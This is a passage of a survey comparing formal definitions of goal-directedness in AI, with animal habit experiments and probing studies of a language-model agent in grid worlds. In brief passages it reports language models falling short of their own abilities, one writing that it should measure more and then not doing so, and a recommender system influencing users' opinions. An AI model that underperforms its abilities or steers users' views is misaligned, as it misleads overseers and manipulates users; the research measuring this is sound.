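Xu and Rivera take another approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They let a reward function depend on actions, so every policy has some reward function for which it is optimal, but they count how common such reward functions are. Imagine drawing a reward function at random, with each reward uniform between −1 and 1, and then following an optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is

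G(π) = P(π | drawn by picking a random reward function) / P(π | drawn at random from all policies).

If an environment has 100 possible policies and one of them is optimal for 6% of reward functions, that policy's G is 0.06/0.01 = 6. A policy that is optimal for only a few peculiar reward functions has a G below 1.

The ratio depends on actions having consequences beyond the next step. Suppose a system maximises only its next reward, and every action in every state has its own random reward. Each policy is then optimal equally often, and every G is 1. When later rewards matter, some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others, typically because they reach parts of the environment where high rewards are more likely.

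Nobody can list all the reward functions in a realistic environment, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies from reward functions and at random, then train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a policy the probability *p* of having come from a reward function, then G = *p*/(1 − *p*). This method is very close to that of Orseau and colleagues. Both compare how well a family of reward maximisers and a family without goals explain the same behaviour, and Xu and Rivera describe their random policies as a rough approximation to the devices.

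In small environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in one state forever. Reward-maximising policies did this less often, and they visited states with more exits. The method worked less well in environments with little structure. When Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for one such environment, even the most common optimal policy appeared no more than three times, so there was little pattern for the classifier to detect.

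They also propose a stricter ratio, which compares policies that are optimal for *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions, with policies that are optimal for reward functions of any kind. Sparseness stands in for simplicity, and it favours policies that plan far ahead. To test this, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies received a training signal from every word fragment, and others from only one or ten random fragments. A classifier that read the models' internal activations ranked them correctly by the sparseness of their training signal, even when their training problems came from a different dataset.

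That result doesn't yet show that the method detects goals. The copies differed in how often they received a training signal, and Xu and Rivera assume that this resembles the difference between sparse and dense rewards. In the small environments, where they could compute optimal policies directly, their classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary rewards.

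Vanessa Kosoy's definition, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, penalises contrived goals by their length. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces something, U a utility function, and M a programming language that fixes which environments the system considers likely. Then

*g*(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by the standard of U. Suppose some goal and set of expectations take 1,000 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 50,000 bits does as well as the observed policy. Then *g* is at least 49,000. A utility function that simply rewards copying π takes about as many bits to describe as π does. Since π itself does perfectly by that standard, the difference is about zero or less, and the contrived goal adds nothing.

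No program can find the exact best action for U, because the system's expectations cover every computable environment. A short program therefore can't match every policy just by working out that action and taking it. But a very short program can approximate the best action by brute force, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. A policy that pursues its goal extremely well may then have a low *g*, which is a weakness in the definition. Kosoy calls the definition tentative and expects to replace its measure of length with one that takes computing resources into account.

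Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies usually score low on *g*. Kosoy also gives two variants of *g* that replace the length of the shortest adequate policy with the chance that a randomly drawn policy does as well. One variant is at most a constant above both *g* and the other variant, but whether all three agree up to a constant is an open problem. Another conjecture, that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function apart from local changes of scale, was false as first stated.

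### Effort and ability

Poor performance can come from a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for failing to separate the two. Tom Everitt is also an author of the MEG paper. The new definition is

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

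A score of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly. A score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

The experiments, run in March and April 2025, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about a centimetre. Averaging nine readings reduces the typical error to about a third of that.

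The researchers tested how well a model could measure by giving it tasks that involved only measuring. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times and got an average of 9.26 centimetres, which was off by 0.2 centimetres. The researchers then simulated 10,000 towers. For each one, they added similar errors to the blocks' true heights and chose the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average height of these towers estimates what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

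In an invented example, two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. A model that measures blocks well enough to average 17.2 centimetres, but averages only 16.5, has a goal-directedness of (16.5 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.68. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 16.5 centimetres would score 1 for the same towers.

Three other tasks tested different abilities. In one, the models knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, they also had to build the towers, while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

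Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the margins of error were too wide to be sure that they fell short. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro read each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a tower without taking them, which was not the best tower available.

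The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did perfectly when it had to plan and build two equal towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as they had when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when building was the only task but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

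Language models can perform worse in longer conversations, so length rather than a lack of effort might explain these results. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

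The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was similar on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that the measure captures a stable trait, though all the tests involved stacking or measuring blocks. The researchers also dropped runs that a model had not finished after about 100 steps, and some of those runs may have shown the lack of persistence they were looking for.

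The method's main assumption is that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model is as careless when measuring a single block as it is on a longer task, the researchers will mistake its carelessness for inability and give it too high a score. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to prefer short answers may be pursuing that preference very effectively when it stops measuring early.

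### What each definition takes as given

Each definition deals with the trivial result by relying on something that a person has to supply.

| Definition | What someone must supply | Why goals that copy the behaviour don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Possible goals, possible devices and a weight for each | Long goals have little weight |
| MEG | An environment for running policies, and the variables that a goal may concern | Goals may not depend on actions |
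| Xu and Rivera's ratio | A probability distribution over reward functions | Each goal counts only for its share of the distribution |
| Kosoy's *g* | A programming language for measuring length | The length of the goal is subtracted |
| Capability-relative measure | The goal, and subtasks that reveal the system's abilities | The experimenter chooses the goal |

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable, because any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. All five definitions fit that claim, but some depend on the frame much more than others. Changing the programming language changes *g* by at most a constant, which hardly matters when *g* is large. Adding a system's actions to the list of variables can raise a deterministic policy's MEG from zero to the maximum. The capability-relative measure lies in between. A model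 can score 1 under one division of a task into subtasks and less than 1 under another, and Everitt and colleagues accept that a score of 1 under one division does not establish full goal-directedness.

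## Judging goal-directedness by interventions and internal states

If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that looks for it and a mouse that can only turn right make the same moves. An experimenter can tell them apart by moving the cheese. Some definitions of goal-directedness are based on interventions like this one, while others depend on the agent's internal states.

### Changing how actions affect the world

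Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. Their test separates mechanisms from *object-level variables*, which describe what happens on one occasion. For the mouse on ice, the object-level variables are its choice of direction, its position after any slip, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the probability *p* that it ends up where it meant to go, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right.

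Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no time to adapt. Keeping the cheese on the left for many trials changes a mechanism. The mouse can then learn from earlier trials, and the experimenter records its policy once its behaviour has settled.

How the mouse should respond follows from a short calculation. Going right wins the cheese more often than going left by

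(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9 the difference is 0.4, so the mouse should go right. Changing *q* to 0.1 makes the difference −0.4, and so does changing *p* to 0.25, because a mouse that usually slips the wrong way should aim for the wrong side. The algorithm for discovering agents uses such changes in four steps:

1. Hold all but two variables fixed, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds. For the mouse, this gives arrows from both *p* and *q* to the policy.
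2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is, the policy stops responding to *p*. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means. The arrow from *q* survives, because nothing in the model lies beyond getting the cheese.
3. Check that the policy responds because of its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the policy should stop responding to *q*. Suppose that cheese crumbs made the ice slipperier. The slipperiness would then vary with the cheese's odds even if slipping made no difference to who ate, so the ice would not count as an agent.
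4. Arrows that pass both checks are *terminal*. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism.

The algorithm labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm always labels variables correctly under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to set each mechanism in any way. Agents also must not share a utility. If a human and a robot assistant have the same goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe the procedure as theoretical and not applicable in practice.

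Applying the adaptation test, even as a thought experiment, can correct a safety analysis. Some recommendation systems might push users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. An earlier analysis found that such a system would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and with it the system's policy. By the adaptation test, the system would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

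### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have run comparable experiments on animals since the 1980s. They call a learned action goal-directed if the animal does it less once the outcome loses its value, or once the outcome no longer depends on the action. Otherwise they call it a *habit*, an action that the surroundings trigger automatically.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first experiment of this kind to use illness. Hungry rats were trained to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some of them then ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group received the same pellets and injections at separate times, so those rats had no reason to connect the two. After several pairings, the rats in the first group ate fewer pellets. In a final test, when pressing the lever produced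 nothing for either group, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

That last test must withhold the pellets because their taste would punish each press, and even a habit would fade. Without them, a rat has a reason to press less only if it remembers that pressing brings pellets and knows that it no longer wants them.

Other versions of the test use fullness instead of illness. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned one action that earned grain pellets and another that earned sucrose pellets. The researchers gave each rat 15 grams of one food for an hour, then ten minutes in which it could perform either action but neither earned food. A rat that was merely full would do less of both, so a rat that cut back only on the action for the food it had just eaten must have known which action earned which food.

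More training tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had earned than after drinking a different flavour. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats' pressing became less sensitive to the value of the food with more training. An observer who watched the pressing only before the reward lost value might see no difference between goal-directed and habitual pressing.

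One animal can also show both kinds of behaviour at once. Earlier exposure to amphetamine makes rats form habits sooner. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, these rats kept pressing a lever for food they had learned to associate with illness, but they checked the food tray less often. Their knowledge that the food was bad guided their tray checks but not their lever pressing. Psychologists therefore apply the term "goal-directed" to particular actions, whereas Kenton and colleagues apply "agent" to a whole system.

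An experimenter can test whether an action depends on its link to the outcome by breaking that link without changing the food's value. Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.2 and no pellets come otherwise. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with probability 0.2 in the moments without a press as well. Pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely, so a goal-directed rat should stop, while a rat with a habit should carry on for some time.

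### How the animal tests fit the causal definition

Both animal tests change a mechanism in a causal model where pressing leads to food and food has some value.

| Test on animals | Mechanism that changes | The same change for the mouse on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluing the outcome | How much the food is worth | The cheese now makes the mouse ill |
| Breaking the link | How pressing affects the delivery of food | The mouse slips half the time (*p* = 0.5) |

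The match is imperfect, mainly because the two tests give the subject different amounts of time to learn. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse practise under the new conditions before they measure its policy, while the devaluation test allows no such practice. A rat with a firm habit can therefore fail the devaluation test and still pass the causal one. The amphetamine experiment includes an example. Some rats kept pressing for the devalued food while no food came, so their pressing was a habit, but they cut back when presses produced the food again. Another group, given a drug that blocks a type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing even then. A psychologist would say that both groups had a habit, but only the second group also failed to adapt with experience, at least during the test.

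Breaking the link raises a different problem, because when *p* is 0.5 the formula above gives zero, so left and right are equally good. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always break ties in the same way, so a perfectly rational mouse might keep going right. Rats have a reason to stop because pressing takes effort, which the causal model would have to include separately. The causal procedure gets round the tie by also trying values of *p* below 0.5, where the mouse does better by switching sides.

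Devaluation also changes the animal, while moving the cheese changes its surroundings. The causal model represents both as changes to the mechanism for utility, so the diagram does not distinguish a change in what a system wants from a change in how the system can get it.

Under either test, a system may fail to adapt because it doesn't know that anything has changed. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry and so had learned that the pellets were less rewarding in that state. Without that experience, an experimenter could mistake the rats' ignorance for habit. To avoid this mistake, Kenton and colleagues require the agent to be aware of each change.

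### Persistence under disturbance

An older tradition looked for goals in a system's ability to correct itself. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow connected purposeful behaviour with *negative feedback*, in which a system adjusts its output in response to the results. A heat-seeking missile does this when it turns to follow its target. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later developed a general version, called the system-property view. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reduces the view to two conditions. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon hunting in a field meets both conditions, as does a human body keeping its temperature near 37°C.

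A thermostat shows how Nagel's view differs from the causal definition. When someone opens a window, the thermostat turns the heating up to correct for this disturbance to the object-level variables. But it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater, which is a change of mechanism. It is therefore goal-directed on Nagel's view but not, by itself, an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

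A system's goal can't be defined simply as what it achieves, because systems can fail. In a standard counterexample, a machine with badly adjusted feedback may overshoot its target every time while clearly aiming at it. The natural fix is to define the goal by what the system would achieve in other circumstances. Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole shows why this is difficult. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it is not crouching there for cream.

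Tugby adds a case in which the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then abandon the mouse, although its goal had been to catch it. In another example from this literature, a bird of prey has the goal of killing its prey but only ever wounds it, so its behaviour fits the goal of wounding. One could require that nothing interferes with the system, but if interference means anything that stops it from reaching its goal, the definition becomes trivial. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property of a system that explains facts about how it would behave but is not reducible to them.

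The devaluation test gives a better answer to Scheffler's puzzle than the system-property view does. The cat would stop crouching at the hole if mice started to make it ill, but not if cream did. The causal algorithm has more trouble because it considers every way the world could work. If crouching at mouseholes produced cream, the cat would crouch for cream, so the algorithm would label both mice and cream as utilities. It finds what the cat values, which is not always what the cat is trying to get now. The salmon is harder for every experimental test, because any experiment can change the goal it was meant to reveal.

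The system-property view also seems to admit too much. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally. They explain goal-directedness by large external structures that guide smaller things within them. Gravity guides the rock, and polarised light in the sky guides a dung beetle rolling its ball away from rivals. Beetles fitted with shields that blocked their view of the sky could no longer steer away from the dung pile. They reserve the word "agent" for systems that contain their own guidance, such as bacteria, so the rock is not an agent.

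López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that stability is not enough for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable pattern. They focus instead on where the standard of success comes from. A user decides what temperature a thermostat should keep, but a cell has to maintain certain conditions or it will fall apart. In their theory, goal-directedness is a tendency to maintain the organisation that keeps a system viable. Agency also requires the system to anticipate what might happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings.

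This rules out the rock and the thermostat, but it can also rule out a program that finds its way out of every maze and adapts whenever someone changes the controls. Such a program would have a goal of its own only if solving mazes helped to keep it going. That may be the right account of what living things have in common, but it leaves out the systems that matter most for predicting what a capable machine will do.

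### Reading beliefs into internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a full description of a machine's workings. A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly and has to infer it from what it senses. The machine has an internal state, which changes with each input and determines each output. It counts as an agent, under a given interpretation, if someone can assign a belief to every internal state so that two conditions hold:

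- *Consistent beliefs.* After each input, the machine moves to a state whose assigned belief is exactly what Bayes' rule requires.
- *Optimal action.* In every state, the output is the best action for the assigned belief and the assigned goal.

An imaginary device detects smells from the left and right. It adds one to a counter for each smell from the right and subtracts one for each smell from the left. It points right if the count is zero or more, and left otherwise. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be hidden on either side, and two-thirds of smells come from the cheese's side. Each smell from the right doubles the odds that the cheese is on the right, so a count of 3 corresponds to odds of 8 to 1. If the goal is to point at the cheese, the device meets both conditions.

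The device meets the conditions just as well if we suppose that two-thirds of smells come from the side without the cheese and that the goal is to avoid the cheese. A count of 3 then represents a belief, at odds of 8 to 1, that the cheese is on the left, and the device still points right. Knowing how the counter works doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. Knowing where the cheese is doesn't settle it either, because Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not true. The device would meet the conditions even if the smells had nothing to do with cheese.

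The definition is very strict in another respect. If the counter stops at 10, one more smell from the right should double the odds from 1,024 to 1 to 2,048 to 1, but the count stays at 10. The device then no longer meets the definition under this interpretation, although it almost always behaves as before. Biehl and Virgo exclude approximate reasoning to keep the definition simple.

Yet any deterministic machine passes under some interpretation. An interpreter can read each internal state as certainty that the outside world is in a matching state, which changes in step with the machine, and then choose a goal that rewards exactly the output the machine gives in each state. The same trick makes circling the goal of a mouse that ignores the cheese. Looking inside a system does not prevent this, because the interpreter is still free to choose the beliefs and the goal.

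Two papers by Simon McGregor and colleagues explore how far that freedom goes. They ignore internal states and consider only outward behaviour, meaning how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An interpretation consists of an imagined environment and an event that counts as success, and it fits a system if the system's behaviour maximises the chance of succeeding at least once. Every system has such an interpretation, because every policy is optimal in an environment where success is certain. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also proves that a policy is the *only* optimal one for some environment and goal if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, one can imagine an environment where a single departure from it makes success permanently impossible. A policy that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic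 ones, and if the mixture is optimal then so are its parts, so it can't be the only optimal policy.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that their work calls into question whether one can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour alone, as Orseau and colleagues set out to do. That conclusion needs qualifying, because Orseau and colleagues give long and contrived goals very little weight, whereas the theorem treats all goals alike. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that its framework provides no way to judge which interpretations are better, and suggests that limits on a system's memory or reasoning might provide one.

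The framework shows that the beliefs which explain a system's behaviour can differ from an observer's. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes a system that may or may not succeed on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. The system can't tell X from Y. Suppose the probability of X is 0.9. The system should still choose B, because it has already succeeded if it is in X. B therefore guarantees at least one success, while A leaves a one-in-ten chance of none. In choosing B, the system acts as though it were sure of being in Y, whereas an observer would bet on X.

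### Maps and plans inside a language model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a real system without requiring them to be exact. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model saw a text version of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

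Some grids also contained a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model needed the key to open it. In another, there was no door, so the key was useless. A third version had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
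| Two paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

Removing the door is similar to breaking the link between a rat's action and its food. The model mostly passes this test, since it collects the key far less often when the key is useless. But three-quarters of its wrong moves in that version were towards the key, and it favoured the path with a key on it. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A psychologist might call this a habit that survives alongside goal-directed behaviour. The lower success rate on the two-path grids with a key is weaker evidence, because a four-point gap over about a hundred pairs of runs could easily be due to chance.

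To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict facts about the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. The researchers treated the resulting map as the model's beliefs and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. The model may therefore have been pursuing its goal sensibly, but with an imprecise map of the grid.

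Two comparisons weaken that reading. On open ground, up to two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even random moves would often fit the decoded map. In mazes without loops, where only one move is best, the figure drops to 37.4%, still above the roughly 25% expected from chance. More importantly, the model's moves were optimal on the real grid 87% of the time but on the decoded map only 82.5% of the time. If the decoded map guided the model, it should fit the moves better than the real grid does. The researchers explain the gap by saying that choosing only the most likely goal position discards the model's uncertainty. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but it would have done so anyway, because more moves then count as correct.

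Other probes were used to test for plans. Before the model had reasoned in writing about its move, a probe could predict its next move 41.5% of the time, and afterwards 66.5%. Before the reasoning, it could also predict all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, however, the map was less accurate and plans of five or more moves were harder to recover from the model's activity.

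A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity recorded from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This intervenes on the supposed belief, just as devaluation intervenes on the value of food. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the symbols for the grid or just before the model's answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model carries information about the goal, but the experiment did not show that it uses the map the probes found to make its choices.

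## Test cases on which definitions of goal-directedness disagree

A small example can test four of the definitions side by side. A mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on either. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

- *Agent probability* is how likely the mouse is to be an agent and not a device, by Orseau and colleagues' formula. The calculation assumes 20 trials, ten with the cheese on each side, and devices that react only to the cheese's side.
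- *MEG* is how much better than chance the goal predicts the mouse's moves.
- The *capability-relative measure* is the mouse's gain over random moves, divided by the gain that its abilities would allow.
- A mouse passes the *adaptation test* if it would change its policy once its moves had different effects. Here an experimenter rewires the grid so that moving away from the cheese wins it.

The moves alone do not determine the result of the adaptation test, so we assume that every mouse except the random mouse and the lookup table relearns after the rewiring. A dagger marks results that follow from the definitions but do not appear in the papers.

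| Case | Agent probability | MEG | Capability-relative measure | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.66† | 0 | 0 | No† |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.85† | 0.69 | −1† | Yes† |
| Always finds the cheese, but the supposed goal is rain | About 0† | 0 | Undefined† | Not for rain† |
| Always goes left, but both ways lead to the same place | About 0† | 0† | Undefined† | Yes† |
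| Lookup table that copies a planner | 0.85† | 0.69† | 1† | No |
| Weak nose, with the cheese's position as input | 0.71† | 0.19 | 1† | Yes† |
| Weak nose, with the smell as input | 0.85† | 0.69† | 1† | Yes† |
| Optimal in CliffWorld, with a goal of one to four squares | – | 37.8 to 18.9 | 1† | Only if it replans† |

The 0.66 for the random mouse looks wrong. If half its moves are right on each side, neither kind of explanation predicts them well, but the agent explanation is slightly more probable because it has only one error rate to fit, while the device explanation has one for each side. In Orseau and colleagues' larger grid, the device explanation was more probable for random moves. Odds as weak as two to one seem to depend mostly on which explanations someone chose to compare.

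The measures disagree most about the mouse that always runs from the cheese, which gets the highest possible MEG and the lowest possible capability-relative score. Its MEG is high because MEG measures how far behaviour departs from chance, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time must be detecting it. Its capability-relative score is low because that measure counts only success at the stated goal. Everitt and colleagues call a negative score "anti-goal-directedness". Giving MEG a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance removes most of the conflict. Agent probability is the same for this mouse and a perfect one, because the formula initially treats all error rates as equally likely, including 100%.

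That symmetry between best and worst depends on the mouse having only two moves. If it has four moves and only one reaches the cheese, constant success gives a MEG of ln 4, or 1.39, and constant failure gives ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29. Constant failure is weaker evidence of goal-directedness here because random moves fail three times in four. The capability-relative score for constant failure also changes, from −1 to −⅓, because random moves average −0.5.

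### Goals that make no difference

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise behavioural definitions using cases like the next two. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is trivially optimal for getting cheese. They conclude that, unless these definitions add further conditions, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

MEG does not give that result, because it is zero for any goal the system cannot influence, such as rain. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get for this goal, so a zero shows only that all behaviours are equally directed at the goal. But in every model, a zero means that the goal predicts the behaviour no better than chance.

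In Rajcic and Søgaard's second case, the cheese becomes a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. They say that the verdict depends on how one models the moves, since different moves might lead to different states with the same utility. They are right that there are two possible scores. A mouse that always goes left has a MEG of zero towards reaching the hole and 0.69 towards being on the left. But these scores are for different goals, and a mouse can consistently have one goal without the other.

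The capability-relative measure is undefined in such cases, although Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that it could handle them because it takes into account how little the mouse can do. The best available performance equals random performance, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. Everitt and colleagues would have to add a rule for goals on which the agent can't do better than random.

The adaptation test treats the two cases differently. No change to the grid would let the mouse affect the rain. But an experimenter can change the grid so that only one side leads to the hole. If the mouse then changes sides, by this test it was already an agent before the change, although its behaviour didn't show it.

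### A table that copies a planner

If a planner works out the best move for every situation and someone copies its answers into a table, the table and the planner make the same moves, so they have the same MEG and the same agent probability. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence, since their AlphaGo example is a network that plays well even without searching ahead.

The table also scores 1 on the capability-relative measure in principle. But in practice, researchers infer abilities from performance on subtasks, and a table with entries only for the whole task would fail the subtasks. The researchers would then underestimate its abilities and give it a score above 1.

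Kenton and colleagues would treat the table like the thermostat, as an agent only when considered together with the process that made it. They regard this as a useful finding, since simple agents often "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them". Someone can treat the table as a planner to predict its next move in the same grid, but doing so would be a mistake for someone who plans to rewire the grid without rebuilding the table.

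### A mouse with a weak nose

The next mouse cannot see the cheese and has to smell it. Its sense of smell identifies the correct side 80% of the time, and the mouse always follows it.

Everitt and colleagues' measure gives this mouse a perfect score. Random moves average 0. The mouse's nose is right four times in five, so the best it can average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which it achieves.

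The mouse's MEG depends on what the modeller treats as the mouse's input. If the input is the cheese's true position, the mouse goes the right way with probability 0.8, and its MEG is 0.19. If the input is the smell, the mouse always makes the same move in response to the same smell, and that policy is the only optimal one, so its MEG is the maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69). MacDermott and colleagues allow both kinds of model. In their main example, the mouse observes where the cheese is, and in another, it only smells which direction to go.

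Two other mice find the cheese as often as this one. One has a better nose but sometimes ignores it, and the other has a perfect nose but is careless.

| Mouse | Nose is right | Follows its nose | Finds the cheese | Capability-relative measure | MEG, position as input | MEG, smell as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak nose | 80% | 100% | 80% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Good nose | 90% | 87.5% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
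| Perfect nose | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With the smell as input, MEG ranks the three mice in the same order as the capability-relative measure. If the input is the cheese's position instead, MEG gives all three the same score, as would any measure that uses only the cheese's position and the mouse's moves. So the disagreement about the weak-nosed mouse comes from the model, not the formulas. Using the position as input treats the nose as part of the system, so its mistakes count against the mouse, whereas using the smell puts the nose outside the system.

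A researcher can get the higher score only by finding out what the mouse smelled. One way is to use Everitt and colleagues' subtasks, since a task that involves only smelling measures how good the mouse's nose is. But a mouse that is careless on that task too would seem to have a weak nose.

Researchers face the same choice of input with language models. Treating the smell, instead of the cheese, as the mouse's input raises its score. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that scoring the model's moves on the decoded map instead of the real grid did not raise its average score at any grid size. The map is therefore a poor candidate for the model's equivalent of the smell.

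### Wide goals and narrow ones

MacDermott and colleagues' CliffWorld experiment varied the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy for each goal would score 1 on the capability-relative measure, because it does as well as possible. MEG for the stated goal, however, fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal widened. More policies do well when the goal is wide, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it.

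MEG for an unknown goal stayed between about 32 and 35, but the score for one square, 34.3, is too low. The search for the best utility function should have covered the stated one-square goal, which scores 37.8, and so found at least that score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a neural network search can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so its result is only a lower limit. Here the result was 3.5 below the stated goal's score, a gap larger than the whole range of the four unknown-goal scores. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the score for an unknown goal stays high as the stated goal widens, but it can't show whether that score rises or falls.

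This result bears on another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections, that it is very hard in general to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin or within a certain time. A mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or only its protein. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that definitions precise enough to make these distinctions may not extend beyond toy examples.

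MEG does distinguish between such goals, and in CliffWorld it scores the narrower one, reaching the nearest squares, higher. Blocking those squares would test whether this is right, because a system that aimed to reach any of the four would then go to the others. MEG gives the wrong answer here because nobody blocked the squares. Measures that use behaviour under only one set of conditions generally have this weakness.

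### Two drawings of one model

MacDermott and colleagues object to the adaptation test on the grounds that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in a causal model drawn with mechanism variables but finds none in essentially the same model drawn without them. The definition does not determine which variables are mechanisms.

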